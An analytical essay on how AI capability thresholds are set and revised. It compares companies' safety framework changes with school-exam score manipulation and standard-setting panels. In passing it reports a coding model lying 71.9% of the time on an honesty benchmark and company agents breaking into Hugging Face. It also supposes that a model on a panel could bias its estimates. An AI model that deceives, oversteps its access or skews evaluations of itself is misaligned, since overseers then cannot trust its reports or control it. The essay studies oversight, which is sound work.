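An organisation with an interest in the verdict can change it in two ways. Suppose a model gets 62 out of 100 on a test with a cut score of 60. The organisation can lower the measured score, for example by finding reasons to disqualify three right answers. Or it can change the threshold, by raising the cut score to 65 or by dropping the safeguards that a score of 60 was supposed to trigger.

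Raising the cut score to 65 would be an honest revision if new trials had shown that people helped by a model at 62 still couldn't carry out an attack. An outsider who sees only the two numbers can't tell whether the threshold was raised for that reason or for convenience. Most experts in the 2024 survey agreed that conflicts of interest can affect thresholds, but that doesn't show how often they do. Schools have produced much better data on this than AI companies have.

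### Teachers who graded their own schools' exams

New York's Regents examinations help decide who graduates from high school. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, covers years when a pupil needed 65 out of 100 on each of five core exams for the standard diploma or, early in that period, 55 for a lower one. The state set these pass marks, and teachers at the pupil's own school graded the exams, including the essays.

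Teachers converted raw points to the final scale with a chart that pupils didn't have, so pupils could hardly aim for exactly 65. If teachers didn't interfere, the number of pupils at each score should therefore rise and fall smoothly. Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the number of pupils at scores away from the pass marks, then compared it with the actual numbers near them. For example, if the curve predicts 1,000 exams just below 65, but only 560 are there and about 440 more than expected are at 65 or slightly above, then teachers raised about 44% of the near misses.

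Between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised 43.9% of the core exam scores that would otherwise have been just below a pass mark. These raised scores made up about 6% of all core exams. The practice was common everywhere, but the rate varied from about 24% at a school near the bottom of the range to 56% at one near the top.

Honest correction seems to explain little of this. The rules required a second grading of maths and science exams that scored from 60 to 64, and a second grader will find real mistakes. But honest corrections would lower some scores as well as raise others, and some would take a pupil well past the pass mark. In maths and science, almost all the extra exams scored exactly 55 or 65. The state graded the tests of younger pupils in the same city centrally, and those scores showed no jump at the cut-offs, although the stakes were also high.

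In 2011, the state told schools to stop regrading exams that fell just below a pass mark, and manipulation dropped by about 80%. The next year, teachers from other schools graded the exams at a few central sites, and the manipulation disappeared.

Dee and colleagues found that school ratings, performance pay and graduation targets couldn't explain the pattern. They argue that many teachers wanted to help pupils. Raising a pupil's score increased their chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But it reduced their chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, probably because some pupils moved on without learning the basics.

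The teachers had no say over the pass marks, so New York had already separated measuring from setting thresholds. The teachers skewed the scores anyway. The study supports keeping measurement away from people who care about the result, but it provides little evidence about whether the teachers would also have moved the pass marks if they could.

### States that chose their own definition of proficient

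American states had the power to move the line under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001. The Act required every pupil to be proficient in reading and maths by 2014, with severe sanctions for schools that fell behind, but each state chose its own test and decided what counted as proficient.

*Performance Standards* (Linn, 2003) describes some of the first responses to the new law. For the purposes of the law, Colorado merged two of its four achievement levels, "partially proficient" and "proficient", into one level called proficient, so many pupils newly counted as proficient with the same scores. Louisiana also redefined its levels. Linn thought the standards for Texas's new test fitted the expectation that states would now aim lower.

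The states defined proficiency very differently. Under the law, a state's starting point was usually the share of proficient pupils at a fairly low-scoring school. In eighth-grade maths, this was 7% in Arizona and 74.6% in North Carolina. On the national assessment, NAEP, 21% of Arizona's pupils and 30% of North Carolina's were proficient, a difference far too small to explain the gap in starting points.

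Federal researchers later put the state cut scores on the NAEP scale. In outline, if 60% of a state's pupils pass the state test, the equivalent NAEP score is the one that 60% of them reach. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* (Bandeira de Mello, 2011) used such comparisons to track state standards from 2005 to 2009. The National Center for Education Statistics cautions that "more rigorous" describes a standard's position on the scale and is not a judgment of the state.

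That caution is fair, because a lower standard isn't necessarily a worse one. Many states had defined "proficient" in the 1990s, when missing it carried no penalty, and it wasn't unusual for 70% of a state's pupils to fall short. Nobody could realistically expect every child to reach that level in 12 years. A state that lowered such a standard might have been correcting a goal that made no sense as a legal requirement, though it also spared its schools from sanctions. Colorado at least kept reporting all four levels to parents, so they could see what the merger had changed.

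Standards stopped falling. K-12 Dive reported that the gap between the states' standards and the national one narrowed between 2007 and 2017, in some cases to almost half. The published comparisons may have embarrassed some states into raising their cut scores, but many also adopted shared curriculum standards in those years, so it is hard to know how much the comparisons contributed.

### The claim about nine of twelve companies

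In September 2026, The Business Times claimed in a caption in *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds, "only to move the goalposts" as competition grew. The caption gives no source, but if this were true, it would be strong evidence that developers can't be trusted with thresholds.

The numbers match a count that METR published in December 2025. Twelve companies had published safety policies, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds. METR did not claim that all nine companies had moved their thresholds. It also counted the companies with published policies, not the twelve leading companies, and its count did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba.

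The second half of the claim resembles a finding in the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger line. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

The caption probably combines two findings, that nine companies had thresholds and that four had weakened their pledges, into the claim that nine companies moved their thresholds. The four had changed what they would do on approaching a threshold, which needn't involve changing the threshold itself. That can matter just as much, since a threshold with no consequences restricts nobody, but it is a different and better supported complaint.

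### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, had four risk levels. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. The second version, published on 15 April 2025, allowed the release of models at the "high" level if OpenAI took steps to reduce the danger. The first version had already applied its limit to the risk left after safeguards, so the practical change was smaller than the move from "medium" to "high" suggests. OpenAI explained the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) by saying that safety would depend increasingly on real-world safeguards as models improved.

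The new version came at a convenient time for OpenAI because it gave the company a clearer way to release its next models. Earlier that year, OpenAI had described its Deep Research model, before safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which is close to the definition of High.

The revision also dropped the two lower levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay by the newsletter writer thezvi, accepts that these levels did little, since every decent model was already at least Medium, but argues that they had helped people judge how dangerous different models were. The first version had also counted a model as Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it no longer considered the risk one of the severe harms the framework covers. It would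 rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models, which thezvi found unconvincing.

Other parts of the revision were stricter. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mostly sceptical review, calls the new version much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company, which the old version had covered in a single sentence. But it calls the sections on safeguards too vague to be much of a commitment.

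In February 2026, OpenAI changed a rule by interpreting it. The company said its framework required less for the internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex than the wording suggested. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, reports that thezvi and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both considered the original wording clear. Gallagher also points out that no independent body could settle the argument before the release.

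OpenAI moved in the other direction that summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face and the company could no longer rule out that its Astra model was Critical, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would revise the framework because it needed a broader approach.

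On 1 September, OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical under the existing threshold. A company looking for an easy verdict could have revised the threshold first. But the verdict allowed a release with safeguards, so it harmed the company less than a ban would have.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that training should take place without live internet access, and that the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until it met OpenAI's standards. In December, OpenAI called for developers to agree on common capability thresholds and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, one aim is to keep cautious companies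 from losing business to careless ones.

### Anthropic's pledge and xAI's limit

Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in February 2026, when its models already passed most of its quick biology tests. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to the pressure, but he is an insider describing the same mechanism that the Regents study found, in which people are tempted to skew a measurement when a lot depends on which side of a threshold it falls.

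Karnofsky's argument is somewhat persuasive. If crossing a threshold no longer forces a company to stop, its testers can report a crossing more freely. But having outsiders do the measuring would also have reduced the pressure not to report a crossing, and Anthropic could then have kept its pledge to stop.

Gallagher raises another problem. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed framework to comply with it. That document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic could therefore weaken its voluntary policy two months later without changing the legally enforceable one. In May 2026, OpenAI also published a separate compliance document, although OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks.

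xAI's rule was unusual because it had a number. In August 2025, its framework set a limit of 50% on how often a model may lie on MASK, a public honesty benchmark. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI's justification was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a model which acts on its own, as coding models often do, may need the limit more.

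xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but since she also describes it as just below the threshold, it must be the rate of lying.) The model might really have become more honest, or xAI might have trained it to do well on a benchmark that anyone can obtain. The score alone doesn't settle which.

It is also unclear how binding the limit was. Gallagher describes it as a bar on release, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that xAI's framework didn't specify how exceeding a threshold leads to safeguards. Either way, the inconsistency was easy to see because the limit was a number. It would have taken longer to show that a model had exceeded a limit on "excessive dishonesty".

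| Date | Change | Model near a threshold | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI permits release at High with safeguards, drops persuasion, adds misalignment inside the company | Deep Research | Mixed | Safety increasingly depends on safeguards; persuasion doesn't fit the definition of severe harm |
| August 2025 | xAI exempts a model from its new limit | Grok Code Fast 1 | Looser | The model is for coding |
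| February 2026 | OpenAI narrows a rule on internal use | GPT-5.3-Codex | Looser | The wording was ambiguous |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Its current models, in biology | Looser | Rivals would carry on |
| August 2026 | OpenAI requires more monitoring and isolation | Astra | Tighter | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities |
| November 2026 | OpenAI describes safety reviews at each stage | GPT-6.1 Astra, held back | Tighter | Safeguards must stay ahead of capabilities |

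Other companies have also loosened some rules and tightened others. Google DeepMind is one of the four companies that weakened their pledges, but it has also extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use.

A company can also avoid a threshold by not measuring. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. In February 2026, its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new evaluations, Google first told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations still applied, and later said that it had done additional ones. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made Gallagher suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

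### What would separate honest revision from convenience

The timing of a threshold revision is poor evidence on its own. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* noted in June 2026 that both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks, so almost any revision will fall close to the release of a model it might affect. It would be more useful to know when someone first proposed the change and which test results the decision-makers had seen by then. Companies have those records and could show them to an auditor.

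The content of the reason also matters. Kaplan's argument doesn't imply that Anthropic's models are less dangerous than it had thought. It implies that pausing alone would do less good. The rule for weighing errors, p > A / (A + M), assumes that a needless restriction costs A and a justified one prevents the whole loss M. If it would prevent only a fraction e of the loss, because rivals will release something similar, the rule becomes:

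p > A / (A + eM)

With A = 1 and M = 99, the threshold is 1% if a pause prevents the whole loss, but about 9% if it prevents only a tenth. So a company could honestly loosen its rule because it had lowered its estimate of e, the share of the loss a pause prevents. But the company makes that estimate itself and profits from a low one. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, so an outsider would want to know what it learned about e afterwards.

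Some companies state this exception in advance, in clauses about rivals' releases. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines these clauses. A developer that uses one hasn't moved its threshold, although the clause may have been too generous from the start.

Developers could also publish the verdicts on their last several models under both the old rule and the new one. If the new rule changes the verdict only on the model awaiting release, the company should explain why it changed the rule. If the new rule also adds restrictions to a model already on sale, the company is less likely to have changed it for convenience.

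A mixed record of revisions is hard to interpret. Suppose an honest company loosens its rules in half of its revisions and tightens them in the other half, while a company acting for convenience loosens them 90% of the time. Three loosenings in a row multiply the odds that a company is acting for convenience by (0.9 / 0.5)³, or about 5.8. A single tightening then multiplies those odds by 0.1 / 0.5, which leaves them only about 1.2 times what they were at the start. Real revisions also differ in importance, and several loosenings on minor points could matter less than one broken pledge.

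### How far the school evidence carries over

Teachers in New York raised scores without much to gain personally. AI evaluators may have shares in the company whose model they test, which could make them more tempted to favor it. But many people go into this work because they worry about AI, and someone who fears a model may decide doubtful cases against it. Paying evaluators from an independent fund would remove only one source of bias.

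Teachers could raise an essay grade more easily than change a multiple-choice answer, and subjects that relied more on essays tended to show more manipulation. Software grades many AI tests, so evaluators may have little discretion over how individual answers are scored. They have more discretion over earlier choices, such as how much elicitation to do or how to count cheating.

In New York, most of the trouble came from a rule under which schools rechecked only exams that had just failed, which left errors in the pupils' favour uncorrected. An AI company creates the same bias if it repeats a test only when the result is unwelcome. In the earlier example of a 100-question test, a model that should have been restricted had a one-in-eight chance of scoring below the 60% cut score. If the company tests such a model with up to three fresh sets of questions and reports the first result below 60%,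 the chance of wrongly clearing the model rises to about one in three. Requiring companies to decide in advance how many times they will run a test, and to report every result, would prevent this while still letting them do the testing.

Outsiders would find it much harder to catch AI companies than Dee and colleagues found it to catch teachers. The researchers had records for about 1.1 million pupils and could see scores piling up at 65, whereas a developer tests only a few important models a year. If a score near a limit is equally likely to fall on either side, five models in a row will land just on the permitted side about 3% of the time by chance. Even five such results would therefore be only moderately suspicious, and xAI's 49% is a single result.

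## Whether a panel could set a defensible threshold for AI capabilities

An independent panel doesn't sell models, so it has less reason than a developer to move a threshold when a model comes close to it. But people who dislike the panel's threshold will ask how it chose the number. If another panel with the same information would have chosen a very different number, a developer whose model falls between the two can fairly object. Education researchers have argued about this problem since the 1970s and have measured how much panels differ.

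### Arbitrary or capricious

In 1978, the education researcher Gene Glass reviewed the methods for setting cut scores and concluded that all of them were arbitrary or built on arbitrary premises. He thought specialists should either make cut scores less arbitrary or abandon them and use test results in safer ways. Two other specialists, Popham and Hambleton, replied that a cut score can depend on judgement without being capricious.

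Shepard, in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, explains that the dispute between Glass and Popham involved two meanings of "arbitrary". A choice can be arbitrary because no fact settles it, or because whoever made it didn't think. Popham's reply answers only the charge of thoughtlessness. Shepard doesn't consider Glass refuted, mainly because people just above and just below any cut score are almost indistinguishable. She adds that judges with different expectations produce different but defensible cut scores, so someone can always challenge the final one.

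Setting a threshold requires judgment even with more data, which only changes what the judges look at. In *Measurement Consequences of Selected Standard-Setting Models* (1976), Jaeger first divided the methods into judgmental and empirical ones, then abandoned the distinction. "All standard-setting is judgmental," he wrote, because someone always has to decide which performance is good enough.

Hambleton, Popham and others also argued that a flawed standard is better than none. Shepard accepts this only if people would be passed or failed anyway, and if the standard's benefits outweigh the harm from its errors. Licensing doctors meets the first condition because someone has to decide who may practise, but judging a school's teaching doesn't, because average scores can show improvement without a pass mark. Linn likewise considers cut scores essential for licences and harmful in reports on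 school performance.

AI thresholds are closer to licences, because a company has to either release a model or hold it back, and someone will make that decision with or without a panel. Whether a panel's threshold would also meet Shepard's other condition depends partly on how large panels' errors tend to be.

### How much panels and methods disagree

In a 1980 study by Jaeger and his colleagues, separate panels of teachers, school administrators and counsellors set passing scores for the same North Carolina tests. Depending on the panel, 9% to 30% of pupils would have failed the reading test, and 14.4% to 71.1% would have failed the maths test.

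The choice of method can matter as much. In a 1981 study by Poggio and colleagues, groups of teachers used four methods to set the passing score on a 60-question reading test for eighth-graders. The methods produced scores of 28, 39, 43 and 48. About 2% of pupils would have failed at the lowest passing score and 29% at the highest.

Jaeger later collected 32 such comparisons between methods. Linn reports that the stricter method typically failed 2.74 times as many people as the more lenient one, so if one method fails 10% of candidates, another might well fail 27%. The ratios ranged from 1, where the methods agreed, to almost 30. A ratio can exaggerate a disagreement when the lenient method fails very few people, but the four passing scores in the 1981 study were themselves far apart.

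Jaeger recommended using several methods and considering all the results. Kentucky did this for 18 school tests in 2000. Three methods produced separate cut scores, and committees of teachers then studied them and recommended final ones to the state board. Linn's figures show what share of pupils each cut score would have rated proficient or better:

| Test | Bookmark | Jaeger-Mills | Contrasting groups | Committees' choice |
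|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary reading | 56.5% | 15.3% | 29.4% | 57.2% |
| Elementary science | 35.4% | 4.7% | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| Middle-school reading | 61.0% | 10.5% | 22.7% | 51.0% |
| Middle-school science | 50.6% | 10.4% | 23.7% | 27.3% |
| High-school maths | 10.9% | 10.9% | 25.9% | 26.3% |

The committees' choice was closest to the Bookmark result in all six elementary subjects and close to the contrasting groups result in high-school maths, so they didn't simply average the results. People still had to choose the threshold, but using several methods showed how uncertain it was and lets outsiders see the options they chose between.

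Linn suggests a direct test of how reproducible a standard is, adapted from an older idea for checking exam questions. Two panels of comparable judges, with equally capable leaders, would follow the same instructions without contact with each other. The gap between their cut scores would show how much the result depends on who served on the panel. The gap would still understate the full uncertainty, because both panels would use the same method and the same rule for picking judges. Agreement within a single panel is a poorer check, because the judges' estimates are no longer independent once they have discussed them.

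### The national achievement levels

Standards set by an independent body can still be disputed, as the achievement levels for the US national school assessment were. In 1993, a National Academy of Education panel called the procedure used to set them "fundamentally flawed", and a National Research Council panel used the same words in 1998. Several respected specialists, including Cizek and Kane, defended both the procedure and the levels. A more favorable evaluation by the National Academies in 2017 found that the Governing Board had documented its 1992 procedure well and had followed the professional standards of the time.

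The levels were demanding. When the assessment first reported them in 1990, a fourth-grader had to do better than about 87% of pupils to count as proficient in maths. Linn adds that no country in an international comparison came close to having all its pupils at that level.

Linn attributes the trouble partly to the standards having no definite use. A technical group advising on the national education goals had said that performance standards specify "how good is good enough", and Linn asks what the performance was supposed to be good enough for. Someone setting a standard for a licence can consider the harm an incompetent practitioner might do, but the people who set the national levels had little to go on except a wish for high achievement.

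An AI panel could avoid this by tying each threshold to a particular safeguard. The label "dangerous in biology" is open to the same objection as "proficient", but a panel could more easily discuss whether a model is capable enough that the company should vet users before giving them full access.

### Ten lecturers and five language models

*AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, by Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, gives more recent evidence on agreement, from a medical school in the United Arab Emirates. Ten lecturers and five language models used a version of the Angoff method to rate the 120 questions of a second-year exam. The lecturers had two hours of training, and the models received the same kind of information, including the correct answers and the students' past grades. The judges did not discuss their ratings.

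Individual lecturers set cut scores from 59% to 81%, but their average was 69.1%, and the models' average was 68.9%. After Kassab and colleagues lowered both average cut scores to allow for measurement error, the same 52 of 73 students passed under either one.

They also estimated how much the average would vary if different judges of the same kind had taken part. The formula for this standard error is

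√[(V + W / q) / n]

Here V is the variance from differences in judges' strictness, W is the variance from judges' inconsistency between questions, q is the number of questions and n is the number of judges. For the lecturers, V was 52.64 and W was 209.50, which gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points for a panel of ten. A single lecturer would have a standard error of 7.4 points, and reducing it to one point would take about 54 lecturers. The five models had a standard error of 1.3 points because they were more alike in strictness.

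That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If all five models learned the same mistaken idea from similar training data, they would agree closely on a bad cut score and the formula wouldn't show the mistake. The models also came close to agreeing on the cut score without agreeing on the performance standard it was supposed to mark. One defined the borderline student by a range of past grades, while another discussed how hard the questions were and never described a student.

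The close match between lecturers and models is more impressive, but it comes from one exam at one school. It may also be hard to replicate, because the paper is inconsistent about the names or versions of two of the models.

### What an AI panel would lack

The lecturers knew the course and students like those taking the exam. A panel setting an AI threshold would have to imagine a borderline dangerous model without a set of models known to be borderline. It would also struggle to use the contrasting groups method, which compares the scores of cases already judged to be on either side of the line, because there are few leading models to sort and many are successive versions from the same few companies.

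AI models can also have uneven abilities. A pupil who gets six out of ten on a test arranged from easy to hard has probably missed mostly the later questions, but a model with the same score may have missed the fourth question and solved the ninth. If the ninth task is the one that stops most attackers, the most important fact about the model is that it can do that task, and you can't tell this from the total score.

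A common scale can still be useful. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, expect a model's abilities to rise together across the steps of an attack. For example, a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. A panel could use one scale to track general progress and add separate cut scores for the few steps that matter most.

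The greatest difficulty is that the threshold has to track harm outside the test. Jaeger discussed a milder version of this problem in 1976. Watching large numbers of trainee teachers at work is expensive, so an examiner might give them a written test instead. Someone then has to decide what counts as good teaching, what written knowledge goes with it, and what score on a sample of questions shows that knowledge. Mistakes can enter at each step, and Jaeger called the list of possible errors "discouraging, if not mind-boggling".

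A panel setting a threshold for AI capabilities has to make more inferences than a panel for a teacher licensing test. It has to connect a test score to a model's ability, that ability to what an attacker could achieve, and the attacker's success to how much harm would follow. An examiner can in principle check the written test by following some newly licensed teachers into the classroom, but nobody can ethically let attackers use a model to see whether a threshold was right.

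### Starting from the harm

Without borderline models to study, a panel can start with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm and how. The judges then replace the borderline candidate with a borderline attacker, someone who would narrowly fail without the AI model and narrowly succeed with it.

AI companies already have different attackers in mind when they set thresholds for cyberattacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares their published thresholds. Amazon's concerns a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, while Microsoft's include both attackers with little skill and experts with large resources. Two panels could set different thresholds for the same reason, but they could find the cause quickly if each had written down which attacker it had in mind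 before choosing a number.

A panel can derive a threshold from a threat model by breaking the attack into steps. Suppose an attack requires three independent steps, which succeed 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 2% of the time. A model that raises the last step's success rate by 20 percentage points, to 30%, triples the attack's success rate to 6%. A model that raises the first step's rate by the same amount, to 70%, increases the attack's success rate only to 2.8%. A panel using this calculation would set its strictest cut score on the last step.

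Jackson and colleagues' workshop report describes a fuller version of this method. Analysts estimate the existing risk from past incidents, and experts give ranges for how much a model with a given benchmark score would change each part of the attack. A computer then draws at random from those ranges many times to produce a range for the yearly damage. A panel could repeat the calculation for increasingly high benchmark scores and set the cut score where the estimated damage first exceeds the panel's limit.

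Uplift trials can replace some of the experts' guesses. The trial by Hong and colleagues estimated a multiplier of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a range that reached 2.62. If that multiplier held for a whole attack, and there were 10 attempts a year that each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without the models, the best estimate would add 0.4 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, and the top of the range would add about 1.6 in 10,000. A panel that limited the added risk to 1 in 10,000 couldn't tell from this trial whether the models exceeded the limit.

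### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors that affect one another, with probabilities attached. Jackson and colleagues' paper on cyber thresholds proposes using such networks to estimate whether a model has crossed a threshold. The networks can combine test results with incident records and expert opinion, and they update the estimate when new evidence arrives.

Here is a very small invented network. There is a 30% chance that a model has a certain hacking ability, and 60% of targets have strong defences. Experts estimate how often an attack would succeed in each case:

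| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the ability | 50% | 10% |
| The model lacks the ability | 10% | 2% |

Averaged over all four cases, the chance of a successful attack is about 11%. Testers then give the model a test that 80% of models with the ability pass, as do 20% of those without it. The model passes, which raises the chance that it has the ability from 30% to 63% and the chance of a successful attack to about 18%. If the panel's limit is 15%, the model is now over it.

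The result depends heavily on the experts' estimates. If they had estimated 30% instead of 50% in the top left cell, the final figure would have been about 13% and the model would have stayed under the limit. A critic can see this and dispute that one estimate, which is better than arguing about "meaningful uplift". But a realistic network needs many more estimates. A factor that depends on ten others, each with two possible states, needs 1,024, and there is little data for most of them.

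The workshop report adds that analysts usually treat the figures in a risk model as independent, although they seldom are. With ten figures, there are 45 pairs that might be related. Participants doubted that more detail would help when the data is so poor, because it could make the result look more precise than it is.

They also warned that a model covering only some of the ways a disaster could happen may give a minimum for the total risk. That minimum is good enough for comparing safeguards but is a poor basis for a threshold, since a panel that treats it as the total will set the threshold too high.

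Researchers can't check these risk models against past disasters, the way insurers check flood models against flood records, because the disasters haven't happened. The workshop report suggests testing parts of the models instead. If a model predicts that AI will double beginners' success rate at one step of a hacking task, researchers can run a trial of that step. Agreement between separately built risk models would also be encouraging, provided they didn't all depend on the same experts.

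Even with a perfect network, the panel would still have to choose the limit. Jackson and colleagues describe defining "intolerable" risk as a challenge for society rather than for statistics. Glass's objection therefore still applies to the choice of acceptable risk, but not to every number in the calculation.

### Reading a threshold from task length

Panels could also measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. Some company thresholds already come close to this. Meta's framework, for example, refers to finding software flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more on average.

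Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so testers can fit a curve to the results and read off the length at which success falls to a chosen rate. In a simple version of the curve, a model completes tasks of length t with probability

P = 1 / (1 + t / h)

where h is the model's 50% time horizon. This is the Rasch model that examination boards use, with the logarithm of task length as the measure of difficulty. Solving for t gives

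t = h × (1 − P) / P

A model might complete 8-hour tasks 50% of the time, 4-hour tasks two-thirds of the time and 2-hour tasks 80% of the time. Its horizon is then 8 hours at a 50% success rate but 2 hours at 80%, so a regulator who announces an "8-hour threshold" without giving the success rate leaves the threshold uncertain by a factor of four. That factor changes if the success rate falls faster or more slowly with task length. Task length is also only a rough guide to danger, since many long tasks are harmless and a short one can be the step an attacker is stuck on.

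### Numbers borrowed by habit

Nothing about danger makes 50% the right success rate, and a panel that adopts it because testers already report it has let the testers make part of its decision. The same can happen with the statistics used to check a test. When people or models grade the answers, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

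kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each call 90 out of 100 answers safe, and they give the same verdict on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.44. If each had called 50 answers safe and they still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

Many AI researchers interpret these figures with the Landis-Koch scale, which calls agreement "moderate" above 0.41 and "substantial" above 0.61. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) points out that the scale was developed for human raters in behavioural science and has "no special authority in AI evaluation". Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. For Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, Caban proposes minimums that rise with the stakes,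 from 0.67 for exploratory work to 0.70 for scoring safety risks and 0.80 where the score decides whether a company may release a model.

These figures are also one person's proposal in a preprint, and a panel shouldn't adopt them just because they are available. The panel could instead work out how often disagreement between graders would change the verdict, and require enough agreement to keep such changes rare.

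### An invented panel at work

In this invented example, a government asks a panel of nine people to set a threshold for one field of dangerous work. The organisers have timed skilled people on 60 harmless tasks that use the same skills, and have listed the tasks in order of how long they took, from 15 minutes to 128 hours. As in the Bookmark method, each panel member is asked to mark a place in the list, here the shortest tasks for which a model that succeeds in half its attempts should have stronger safeguards.

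The judges first place their bookmarks alone, at 4, 4, 8, 8, 16, 16, 32, 32 and 64 hours, with a median of 16. One judge who chose 4 hours explains that beginners mostly fail at short practical steps, so a model that helps with those is already dangerous. The judge who chose 64 replies that an attack takes months, and that help with half a day's work won't enable anyone to complete one.

The organisers then show them what three possible thresholds would mean. The multipliers come from imaginary uplift trials, and the risk figures again assume that each attempt would have a 1 in 100,000 chance without AI:

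| Threshold | Current models restricted, out of 12 | Beginners' success multiplied by | Added yearly risk with 10 attempts | Added yearly risk with 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 9 | 1.2 | 0.2 in 10,000 | 0.8 in 10,000 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 32 hours | 1 | 4 | 3 in 10,000 | 12 in 10,000 |

The government has set the limit at an added risk of 1 in 10,000. In the second round, the judges place their bookmarks at 4, 8, 8, 8, 8, 16, 16, 16 and 32 hours, and the median falls to 8. Most of the judges have accepted the estimate of 10 attempts a year. If they had believed the estimate of 40, they would have needed a threshold only a little above 2 hours.

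Showing the judges how many models each threshold would restrict is open to dispute, just as showing judges the likely pass rates is in professional exams. But the number is relevant because needless restriction is one of the harms that the threshold is supposed to balance. The organisers should still hide the models' names, because a judge who knew them might move a bookmark to spare or catch a particular company.

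In *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions*, James and Stone's discussion of exam pass marks, Stone suggests describing a change to a cut score by the content it gives up. The panel could do this before it votes. Moving from 8 hours to 16 would mean accepting, without stronger safeguards, models that can do the tasks in between. The judges should read those tasks and say whether they are comfortable with that. But Stone is wary of repeated rounds that bring in outside comparisons, and would probably object to the column that counts restricted models.

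### A second panel

Suppose the government convenes another nine people, who use the same tasks and instructions and arrive at a median threshold of 16 hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon is over the first panel's threshold but under the second's. If horizons double every six months, the panels disagree by about six months on when the restrictions should start. That could matter a great deal to a company, but it is a much narrower dispute than whether models are dangerous at all.

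If the panels set different thresholds, their records should show why. They may have imagined different attackers, accepted different estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, or disagreed about how much risk is tolerable. More research might settle a disagreement about the number of attempts but not one about tolerable risk, which is a reason for the government or legislature to set the risk limit before the panels meet.

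The choice of judges could matter as much as it did in North Carolina. The workshop's participants thought that useful estimates require knowledge of both a field and AI, and that few people have both. They also expected broad participation to make a decision more legitimate but harder to reach, and to give interested parties more chances to apply pressure. A government could have a wider group discuss the acceptable risk and a smaller group of experts choose the cut score.

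It would be safer to use language models to check the human panel's reasoning than to give the models votes. They would be cheap extra judges, and the medical school's results are a reason to consider them. But as the workshop report points out, they would be helping to set limits on systems like themselves, a problem that doesn't arise with a biochemistry exam. A capable model might recognise the purpose of the exercise and bias its estimates, and officials might not trust the result even if it were accurate.

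The government could use both panels' numbers rather than average them. It could clear models below 8 hours, apply the safeguards to those above 16, and require further tests for those in between. If it considers a missed danger much worse than a false alarm, it could also apply the safeguards during those tests.
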